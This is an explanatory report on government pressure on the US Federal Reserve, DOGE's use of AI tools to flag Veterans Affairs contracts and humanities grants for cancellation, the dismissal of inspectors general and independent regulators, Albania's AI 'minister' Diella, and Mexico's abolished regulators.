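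In March, Chief Judge James Boasberg canceled the subpoenas at the Fed's request. *Judge Concludes Grand Jury Subpoena to Fed Had Improper Purpose* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of his reasoning. Courts presume that a grand jury investigation is proper, so the Fed had the heavier burden at first. But the more evidence it produced of an improper purpose, the more the government had to show in return. Showing that the documents were relevant to a possible crime was not enough, because prosecutors can seek relevant documents for a bad reason.

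The evidence favoring the Fed included at least a hundred statements in which Trump or his deputies attacked Powell or pressed him to lower rates. Prosecutors said that the building project had gone far over budget, "raising the specter of fraud", and that Powell's testimony contained "possible discrepancies", which they did not identify. Boasberg answered that buildings often go over budget and concluded that the prosecutors' stated reasons were pretexts.

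Most of this evidence concerned the president's motives, although a prosecutor had issued the subpoenas. Boasberg inferred the prosecutor's motives from the president's. The president had appointed the prosecutor, Jeanine Pirro, and could fire her, and the prosecutor in a neighbouring district had recently lost his job for refusing to pursue the president's opponents. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on how openly Trump had spoken. His motives would have been much harder to establish if he had kept his views on interest rates to himself.

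Prosecutors asked the judge to reconsider and offered a timeline meant to show that their suspicions were genuine. He refused on 3 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. Three weeks later Pirro closed the investigation and left the review of the renovation costs to the inspector general, according to The Daily Signal's *Justice Dept to Close Investigation of Federal Reserve Renovations* (2026).

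The complaint about cost was largely right. The inspector general reported on 30 September that the Fed had not obtained a comprehensive estimate at the start or set a maximum price, which could have forced the contractor to absorb inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (2026). He found no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone had committed a federal crime. The Fed had some warning of the problems, since his office had published an audit in 2021 titled *The Board Can Improve the Management of Its Renovation Projects*.

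None of this contradicts Boasberg, who had to decide why prosecutors wanted the documents. A real problem makes a better pretext than an invented one because the target has to spend time defending something that went wrong. On the day of the report, Trump wrote that Powell "can't manage a Building" and shouldn't be allowed to manage interest rates either.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 2 October that the Justice Department would not reopen its probe into Powell, according to Brown's *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell* (2026). Powell's term as chair had ended in May, as scheduled, and Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, had replaced him. Unusually, Powell stayed on as one of the seven governors, a post he can keep until January 2028. He said the administration's legal actions had left him no choice, so the pressure probably kept Trump from filling that seat.

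Warsh has promised an independent audit of the project and brought in the General Services Administration as a consultant. The agency answers to the president, but it is an obvious choice because it runs most federal buildings. Advising on construction contracts gives it no influence over interest rates. A similar arrangement for the Fed's budget or computer systems would deserve more suspicion.

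### The case against Lisa Cook

The administration accused Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, of dishonesty rather than waste. In August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency, alleged that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies it. Trump announced within days that he had fired her, the first such attempt in the bank's 111-year history. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause".

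On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. It held that courts may review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that Cook should have had notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. It also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. According to the ruling's official summary, any alleged misstep could otherwise become "a ready pretext" for removal, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

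The court did not decide whether Trump had good cause. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the alleged fraud was enough. Justice Samuel Alito objected that the majority had settled difficult questions before lower courts had established the facts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). On the same day, the court let presidents dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will, which makes the Fed an exception.

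The administration dropped its appeal in July, according to Raw Story's *Trump abandons appeal after Supreme Court smackdown* (2026), and then tried to provide the procedure that had been missing. In October the White House set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to remove Cook. All three members are Trump's appointees, including Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser. Cook refused on 17 November to take part, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'* (2026) reports that the hearing is due on 14 December. Both sides have asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026), and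 Cook was still a governor in early December.

Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 without having to prove misconduct. Official inflation there passed 85 percent in October 2022, though high energy prices also contributed.

Automation could make it much easier to find grounds for accusations like the one against Cook. Governments hold tax, mortgage and company records on nearly every senior official, and an AI system could search all of them for inconsistencies in an afternoon. Most people who have filled in many forms have made a mistake on at least one. A government could then examine every member of a rate-setting committee and publish only what it found on those who voted against its wishes. This is a guess about the future, since Cook's case needed only one official and a few mortgage documents.

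### What central banks use AI for

The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, reported to the G20 governments in October 2025 on how public authorities use AI. Central banks use it to clean and compile statistics, forecast inflation, look for suspicious payments and supervise commercial banks. The European Central Bank's supervisors have a tool called Athena that searches large collections of documents about banks. Michele Bullock, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to formulate or set policy.

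The central banks generally run these tools themselves, but many of the language models inside them come from a few private companies. In the United States, the executive also has some say. The White House budget office's April 2025 rules on AI require independent regulators, including the Fed's board, to list their uses of AI and put safeguards on the riskiest ones. These duties are sensible and do not affect interest rates. Bank supervision is more exposed to presidential control, because a February 2025 executive order that tightened that control over independent agencies exempted the Fed's monetary policy but not its oversight of banks.

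There is no well-known case of a government using AI to reduce a central bank's independence. If it happened, it would most likely be through the information used to make decisions. A model that summarises hundreds of interviews with businesses could make the economy look slightly weaker than it is. If that moved estimated output from 1 percent above potential to 1 percent below, Taylor's formula would give an interest rate one percentage point lower, and the committee would still believe it had decided independently. To arrange this, the government would need access to the bank's systems or to its supplier.

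Anyone could have checked Friedman's computer, though it would have been crude. An AI system that set the rate might well forecast better than Taylor's formula, but outsiders could not work out its answer with a calculator, so they could not tell whether a change in the rate came from a change in the economy or in the model.

People are also already citing AI in the argument over interest rates. In November 2025, before Trump nominated him, Warsh argued that AI would hold down inflation by making workers more productive. The economy could then produce more without overheating, so the output gap would be smaller and Taylor's rule would give a lower rate. Other economists reply that heavy investment in AI pushes the neutral rate up. Warsh may be right, but it will take years to find out, and in the meantime his forecast suits Trump, who wants lower rates.

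## Did the 2025 US efficiency drive weaken auditors and independent agencies?

The Federal Reserve kept most of its legal protection in 2026, but many other American watchdogs and regulators lost theirs during the efficiency drive. Dismissals and withheld money weakened the watchdogs. The drive's staff also used AI to pick contracts and grants for cancellation, but they used these tools mostly inside bodies that the president already controlled.

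### An advisory body with access to nearly everything

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025. Despite its name, it was not a department, which only Congress can create. The order renamed the US Digital Service, an office President Obama had set up in 2014 to repair government websites, and put it in the Executive Office of the President. It also set up a temporary organisation within the renamed service, due to expire on 4 July 2026. Elon Musk led the effort until May 2025, although someone else formally ran the service.

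The order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and software. It required agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems. Each agency also got a DOGE team, which was supposed to advise the agency's head but not make decisions. The government's lawyers cited this limit in the Supreme Court when they argued that DOGE was "purely advisory" and therefore exempt from freedom-of-information law.

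Some of the modernisation was real. Federal staff had for decades processed retirement applications on paper in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania, and in 2025 the government moved the applications online with DOGE's help.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in court that members of the DOGE team had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

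In April 2025, Daniel Berulis, who worked on computer systems at the National Labor Relations Board, alleged that DOGE staff had obtained broad access to those systems and that about ten gigabytes of data had then left the network. The board is an independent agency that rules on conflicts between unions and employers, and Musk's company SpaceX was fighting it in court at the time. The board replied that it had never given DOGE access and had found no breach. Berulis's allegation is serious, but it does not establish who took the data or whether anyone used them.

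*DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (Williams, 2026) reports that DOGE had in effect shut down by late 2025. The government's personnel office took over some of its work, and many DOGE staff moved to other agencies. The temporary organisation formally expired on schedule, but the executive order that created DOGE sets no end date for the renamed Digital Service.

### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

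In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. DOGE sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no government or health care experience, who had written an AI tool to review them by his second day. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it produced.

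The program sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to older OpenAI models that the VA had already licensed. In a first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's value, and in a second it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the start of the prompt, which instructed the model to spare medical-record systems that directly supported patient care. The main test was whether a contract directly supported patients. The prompt also listed kinds of work that the VA's own staff could supposedly take over.

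The model got many basic facts wrong. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged the VA's internet service on the grounds that an internet connection is several steps removed from treating a patient. It found no information about a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and flagged it for lack of evidence that it was essential. It also flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could do, although a hiring freeze was in force.

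ProPublica also noticed that every clarification added to the prompt to fix a past mistake addressed the model flagging too few contracts. Lavingia recalled that a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If the people running a tool correct only its failures to flag contracts, the list will grow regardless of what the contracts contain.

Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list of more than 2,000 contracts and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". But VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some staff had to defend a threatened contract in 255 characters or fewer, which suggests human review was not always thorough.

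By June 2025 the reporters had found that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts had been cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's lists. No court seems to have ruled on the tool.

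Lavingia published his code, which Poland's justice ministry has never done with SLPS. Outsiders could read the rules for flagging contracts, but without a reliable list of cancellations they could not tell what effect the rules had.

The VA may well have good uses for AI. One of its officials wrote to DOGE that disability claims took 130 days on average and that a small pilot had handled 3 percent of recent claims in under 30 days. Faster processing would help veterans directly, and an appeal could correct a wrong decision.

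### A chatbot screens humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research and public projects in fields such as history and literature. Congress gave its chair the power to award grants, but the chair must normally consider the advice of a 26-member council first. The president appoints the chair, so the NEH is less independent than a court or an audit office. But the law sets a procedure for its grants, and in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails and sworn testimony to reconstruct how DOGE bypassed it.

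Trump removed the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in March 2025, and Michael McDonald became acting chair. Within days two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived to cut spending. NEH staff had already rated Biden-era grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and put some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

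He then used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling grants that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. For each grant, he pasted in a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The chatbot had to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

The question was so broad that almost any subject could count as DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry, an edition of ancient Roman laws and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, on the grounds that this would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. A discussion series on Chinese American veterans counted as DEI, but a similar one for veterans in West Texas did not.

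McDonald received the resulting list without being told that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason for cancellation showed no link to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name as the signature and sent them from an address outside the NEH. Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic to hurry him.

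On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants was unlawful because DOGE had no legal authority to make the decision, the government had punished people for their viewpoints, and it had sorted grants by race, sex, religion and other protected traits. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision and that a newly elected administration may change its priorities. McMahon accepted that it could change its priorities for future grants, but found that McDonald had merely lent his name to DOGE's choices. She also held that the government is responsible for a chatbot's classifications once it acts on them.

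The ruling requires the government to withdraw the cancellations but does not order anyone to pay the grants. The use of ChatGPT came to light only because McMahon rejected the government's first set of 27 documents as incomplete, after which the government produced about 3,700 more.

ChatGPT probably had little effect on the number of grants cancelled and mostly supplied written reasons for decisions DOGE would have made anyway. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. It had marked 1,057 of the listed grants as DEI, and according to Cavanaugh none of those could be kept. It listed the other 420 or so because they dated from the Biden years. Even without the DEI mark, a grant had about a nine in ten chance of cancellation.

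### What did the drive save?

DOGE claimed $215 billion in savings, about 3 percent of a year's federal spending. It had first aimed to save $2 trillion, then cut that goal to $1 trillion. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reports that DOGE's published receipts do not fully document the claimed savings.

Many of the contract figures are too high because DOGE counted each contract's ceiling, the most an agency could spend under it. Suppose a contract allows up to $100 million, the agency planned to spend $10 million, and it has already spent $8 million. Cancelling it saves $2 million, but DOGE might report $92 million. In August 2025, Politico examined $32.7 billion in contract savings claimed by DOGE and could confirm about $1.4 billion. In December, The New York Times found that at least 28 of DOGE's 40 largest claims were wrong.

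The humanities grants are a small example of the same problem. DOGE announced $163 million in savings from them. McMahon put the value of the cancelled grants at over $100 million, and her ruling may erase much of the savings.

The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, a real reduction if the aim was a smaller government. But salaries are a small part of the budget, and total spending still rose by about 4 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly because of pensions, health care and interest on the debt. A government can sincerely try to save money and still not save much, so these figures alone don't show that saving money was a pretext.

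### Dismissing the inspectors general

An inspector general is an auditor inside a department who investigates waste and fraud and reports to both its head and Congress. The president may remove an inspector general, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". It gave Congress no advance notice and no individual reasons.

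Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The requirement to give reasons therefore did little to protect the inspectors from a president willing to ignore it.

Presidents of both parties have removed inspectors general before. Ronald Reagan dismissed all those he inherited in 1981, though he later reappointed several, and Barack Obama removed one in 2009. A new president may reasonably want auditors he trusts. But efficiency is a poor explanation for the 2025 dismissals, since finding waste is an inspector general's job. The inspectors general's joint council estimated that audits and investigations in the 2023 fiscal year identified potential savings of $93 billion. That figure warrants some caution,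 as DOGE's does, because agencies do not act on every recommendation.

Two more actions came closer to punishing inspectors general for their work. In February 2025 the inspector general of the US foreign aid agency reported that the administration's dismantling of the agency had put $489 million of food aid at risk. The White House fired him the next day. In October the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors general's joint council, and several inspectors general's websites went offline. The budget office released part of the money after senators of both parties objected.

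Deputies took over most of the vacant posts, so audits continued. The president does not appoint the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who kept his post and finished reviewing the Fed's renovation.

### The audit office that said no

In May 2025 DOGE asked to place a team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. GAO refused, saying that it belonged to Congress and that the president's executive orders did not bind it. GAO was already auditing DOGE's handling of data at several departments, so a DOGE team could have seen the files of an investigation into DOGE. GAO needed no lawsuit to keep DOGE out, because only Congress, not the president, can dismiss its head.

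The Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) findings were harder to enforce. A 1974 law restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved, and GAO reports violations. During 2025 it found that the administration had illegally withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers, libraries and museums, preschools for poor children, and medical research. The White House budget office rejected the findings, and its director, Russell Vought, dismissed them as inconsequential.

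To some extent he was right. In August 2025 an appeals court held that organisations waiting for foreign aid could not sue under the 1974 law, and in September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion in aid for a similar reason. These rulings left GAO as the main body able to sue under the law, which it had done only once before 2025, in 1975.

Republicans have long suspected GAO of favouring Democrats. GAO found in 2020 that Trump had illegally withheld military aid to Ukraine, and in 2021 that President Biden's pause in building the border wall was a lawful delay. It explained that steps such as environmental reviews had delayed the wall, whereas Trump had held back the aid for policy reasons. The distinction is sensible, but a president's opponents will often disagree about which delays are administrative.

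House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half for 2026, but Congress kept it roughly level. GAO could also be weakened through the choice of its leader. Gene Dodaro's fifteen-year term ended in December 2025, and an official he had chosen became acting head. The president nominates a permanent successor after a commission of congressional leaders suggests names, and the Senate must approve the nominee.

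### Who may dismiss a commissioner?

Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, usually have several members from both parties. Congress let presidents remove FTC members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative member over policy, and two years later the Supreme Court ruled the firing unlawful in *Humphrey's Executor*. For 90 years, that decision protected members of many such agencies from being fired over policy.

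Trump began removing members of independent agencies in his first weeks. In March 2025 he fired both Democrats on the FTC, writing that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. He did not cite inefficiency, one of the few lawful grounds for dismissal. ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, describes the firings as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists.

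The dismissals also left some agencies with too few members to act. The labor board could not decide cases for most of 2025. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, also could not decide cases for about six months, while the efficiency drive was dismissing thousands of workers. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, lost its quorum that spring after Trump removed a Democratic member and other members left.

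In May 2025 the Supreme Court let two of the dismissals stand while lawsuits continued, but it described the Federal Reserve as "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. On 29 June 2026 it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. It found the limits on removing FTC commissioners unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that some offices, such as the courts and the Federal Reserve, lack executive power. He didn't include agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

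The administration's defence is that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and that he cannot answer for officials he may not dismiss. Roberts adopted this reasoning. Smith (2026) stresses in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the ruling gives the power to any president. Biden used a similar power in 2021, when he fired the head of Social Security despite a law that allowed removal only for neglect or misconduct. The defence is strong for an agency like the FTC, which writes rules and sues companies even though voters cannot remove its members.

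This argument is weaker for auditors. An inspector general makes no policy and cannot order a department to do anything, so removing one gives voters little extra control over what the government does, but it gives the president more control over what voters learn about the government. Roberts also left room for bodies like GAO, writing that Congress may have "independent agencies to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

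### Did AI do the work?

The order of events suggests that dismissals weakened these institutions, and that AI mainly supplied speed and justifications. The other reading is that AI itself weakened them, because it let a handful of outsiders make decisions that used to need hundreds of experts.

| Date | Action | Could the president already dismiss the body's head? | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
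| 24 January 2025 | White House dismisses about 17 inspectors general | Yes, with notice and reasons | No |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump fires a labor board member | Only for neglect or malfeasance | No |
| March 2025 | DOGE begins screening VA contracts | Yes | Yes, to flag contracts |
| 18 March 2025 | Trump fires two FTC members | Only for cause | No |
| 1–3 April 2025 | DOGE cancels NEH grants | Yes | Yes, to write reasons |
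| May 2025 | DOGE asks to enter GAO | No | No |

DOGE did take over at least one body that Congress had set up to be independent, the US Institute of Peace, which works on foreign conflicts. Trump removed most of its board in March 2025, and its new leaders soon put Cavanaugh, who had just been at the humanities endowment, in charge. This takeover didn't require AI either. A judge ruled it unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended her ruling.

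AI did make it easier for officials to say that they had met the 30-day deadline for reviewing the VA's contracts. Lavingia, who built the tool they used, said that nobody could do the review by hand in that time. This fits part of Salvaggio's argument that AI gives governments excuses, though Fox's keyword search shows that a much older technique could also produce a long list of grants to cancel. Rozenshtein's prediction that AI would let a president direct the whole bureaucracy does not describe these cases well, because DOGE's tools were crude and there is no evidence that the president knew what they recommended.

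The dismissals of inspectors general also mattered for oversight of the AI. The White House removed Michael Missal, the Veterans Affairs inspector general, in January 2025, about two months before Lavingia ran his program there. Missal's office could demand records of who cancelled which contract, and a deputy could still have used that power, but anyone acting in the post knew that Missal had been removed. A more capable model would probably have read the contracts correctly, but it would not have reduced his successor's risk of being dismissed.

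## What do Albania's AI minister and Mexico's abolished regulators show?

DOGE's use of ChatGPT to justify cancelling grants came out only through a lawsuit, whereas Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, publicized his AI system. In September 2025 he announced that a chatbot called Diella would join his cabinet and remove corruption from public tenders. Nine months earlier, Mexico had amended its constitution to close seven regulators and watchdogs, which did not require AI. Both governments promised honest and cheaper administration.

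### A minister made of software

Diella began in early 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), the government's IT agency, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. It appears on screen as a woman in folk costume, with the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha.

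Rama argued that a program has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports that he called Diella "my daughter" and contrasted its loyalty with the patronage common in Balkan politics. He had good reason to worry about tenders, because Albania is negotiating to join the European Union and public procurement is among the subjects on which the EU expects results first. The talks began in 2022, and Rama hopes to finish them by 2027.

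In September 2025 President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees that mentioned the virtual minister, Diella, and made Prime Minister Rama responsible for it. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* describes Diella's task as overseeing public procurement. *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that when an avatar of Diella addressed parliament days later, it used Rama's speaking time because the decree had made Diella his responsibility.

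Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down both provisions, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's notice, in which the court rejected three possible grounds for review. It found that the decrees were not general rules because they affected only the prime minister, that the members of parliament were not a party to any dispute over powers between state bodies, and that it could not examine whether a minister was eligible for office because no real office-holder was involved.

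The court's full reasoning followed on 9 November. The judges described Diella as an AI program used to process data in tenders, with no legal capacity and no ministry, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have repealed the provisions as unconstitutional.

Rama won the case, but the court's reasoning leaves his minister without any authority. The court also said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. If an official awards a contract because Diella recommended it, the official has made the award and must answer for it. This helps a losing bidder, who can complain to the Public Procurement Commission and then go to court, but it does not help much if the official cannot explain the recommendation.

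### What an honest evaluator would miss

Much of the corruption in tendering happens when officials write the criteria, before anyone compares the bids. Suppose a ministry wants a computer system. Company A offers it for €10 million and gets 70 points out of 100 for quality, while company B asks €11 million and gets 90. The price score is the lowest bid as a percentage of the company's bid, so A gets 100 and B gets about 91.

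| Weight of price and quality | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% price, 20% quality | 94.0 | 90.7 | A |
| 60% price, 40% quality | 88.0 | 90.5 | B |

An incorruptible evaluator would apply either set of weights correctly, so an official who knows both companies can choose the winner by choosing the weights, or by requiring a certificate that only one company holds. AI could still help, for instance by comparing the criteria with those of similar tenders and flagging unusual ones. But somebody would have to investigate the flags, including those about the government's own IT agency.

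Prosecutors allege something similar at AKSHI. Albania's Special Prosecution Office (SPAK), which handles corruption and organised crime, suspects that officials tailored the criteria of several large tenders to favour certain companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Courts placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Karçanaj now has to report regularly to the authorities instead, and she appeared at the prosecutors' office on 12 October 2026. She remains a suspect and has not been convicted.

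The case concerns AKSHI's purchases, and nobody has shown that Diella handled any of them. It therefore doesn't establish the claim in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) that Diella was a smokescreen for embezzlement. Rama could have believed in the project and still given it to an agency that was rigging its tenders. But the people under suspicion were running the system meant to end such practices, and AKSHI answers to the government whose contracts Diella would examine.

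SPAK has meanwhile pursued tender fraud through ordinary prosecutions. It has sent a former deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, and 27 others to trial over ten tenders that it says cost the state more than 5 billion lek (about €55 million), BalkanWeb's *Dërgoi për gjykim Belinda Ballukun dhe 27 të pandehurit e tjerë* reports. Albania created the office in a justice reform that the EU had pressed for, and its prosecutors do not take orders from ministers. Whatever the verdict, they have brought a case against someone near the top of the government. It would be harder to use software maintained by the prime minister's own agency against someone that senior.

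### Diella's job in late 2026

More than a year after the appointment, the government was still describing AI in tendering largely as a plan. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice from the Media and Information Agency, says the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wanted it in place by the autumn of the following year to automate procedures, cut costs and increase transparency. *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from the Albanian broadcaster Abc News, reports her saying that its use would begin "within the autumn".

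On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing, but accounts of Diella's part in it vary. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* says everything passes through Diella, 24 ore's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* says it oversees the process, and Kiko (2026), in *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, says it helps businesses. A system that every file must pass through could delay or rank files, whereas a help desk for bidders has no influence over who wins. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reports that a second assistant, "Gjoni", is to follow.

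Centralising purchasing may matter more than either assistant. 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* notes that Rama also urged local governments to move their purchasing to the central system. Central buyers can get better prices, and a few well-watched officials may be harder to corrupt than hundreds of scattered ones. But elected mayors, some of them from the opposition, now choose their own contractors. If they join, a body under the national government will run those tenders, even if Diella is switched off.

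Bisha, the actress, has sued Rama, the government and AKSHI to have the AI minister suspended. She says her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania, according to Tirana Times. The government denies wrongdoing.

### Mexico's seven closures

Mexico built up its autonomous bodies between the 1990s and 2014, partly because a single party had governed for most of the twentieth century and few people trusted ministries to supervise themselves. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing populist, thought these bodies were expensive, redundant and friendly to private interests. In February 2024 he proposed an "organic simplification" amendment to reduce the number of public bodies. His party, Morena, won that June's elections, and its coalition received almost 73 percent of lower-house seats with about 54 percent of the vote. The amendment took effect in December 2024 under his successor,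 Claudia Sheinbaum.

Mexican voters knew of the plan before the election, which gives it a better democratic claim than Hungary's 2011 laws had. Some of the complaints about the regulators were also fair. Parties in the Senate had shared out seats on the boards, and several board members had spent public money badly.

| Body | Work | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| INAI | Access to information, data protection | Anti-corruption ministry |
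| IFT | Telecoms and broadcasting | Commission inside the digital transformation agency; competition cases went to the competition commission |
| Cofece | Competition | New commission attached to the economy ministry |
| CRE and CNH | Energy, oil and gas | Commission under the energy ministry |
| Mejoredu | Evaluating education | Education ministry |
| Coneval | Measuring poverty, evaluating social programmes | INEGI, the autonomous statistics institute |

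The government promised to put the savings into a pension fund for low-paid workers, but the seven bodies together cost only roughly 5 billion pesos a year in a federal budget of about 9 trillion, or one peso in every 1,800. The saving is smaller still because their successors also need staff and offices. Duplication was a better argument for mergers, though a merger does not have to put the work under a minister. Coneval's work went to INEGI, a statistics institute that takes no instructions from the government and that published its first poverty figures in August 2025 using Coneval's method. The work of at least some of the other six bodies could also have gone to an independent institution.

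### Asking a ministry for a ministry's records

INAI, the transparency institute, had seven members chosen by the Senate for fixed terms. When a government agency refused to release a document, the person who had asked for it could appeal to INAI, whose orders the agency had to follow. In 2023, before the institute closed, López Obrador vetoed two new members, which left it unable to decide anything for several months, until the Supreme Court let it meet with four members.

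INAI could also challenge the president's orders in court. No successor has that power, and a ministry whose head the president can dismiss would not use it. In 2021 López Obrador declared his large infrastructure projects, including a railway across the Yucatán peninsula, to be matters of national security, which made their records easier to withhold. INAI sued him, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court struck the order down. He issued a new one the same day.

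Since March 2025 an office inside the anti-corruption ministry, called Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), has heard appeals against refusals by the federal executive. Congress, the courts and other bodies mostly review their own refusals through internal auditors. People who lose can go to a federal court, but that takes longer and usually requires a lawyer. The new law also froze most pending appeals for 90 days.

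Journalists and transparency groups who examined the office's first months of decisions reported that it had dismissed the great majority of appeals, often on formal grounds. INAI had also dismissed many appeals for missed deadlines or missing details, but it regularly ordered agencies to search again or to release a document. The handover probably inflated the office's early dismissal figures, because the office took on INAI's unfinished cases along with the new law's deadlines.

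A fair comparison has to count every appeal. Suppose the old and new bodies each receive 1,000. The old one dismisses 300 and rules for the applicant in 400 of the other 700, a success rate of 57 percent. The new one dismisses 900 and rules for the applicant in 60 of the other 100, a success rate of 60 percent. A government that wants to look open would publish the success rate, which has risen, even though the share of all applicants who get anything has fallen from 40 percent to 6 percent.

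### The digital agency and the telecoms regulator

Sheinbaum also created the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency, which has the rank of a ministry, to build government software and simplify paperwork. Her April 2025 telecoms bill would have given the agency most of IFT's powers and let the authorities temporarily block digital platforms. Critics said the blocking power could be used for censorship. Sheinbaum denied that this was the aim, and the Senate slowed the bill down. The law that passed that summer dropped the blocking power and created a five-member commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate approves.

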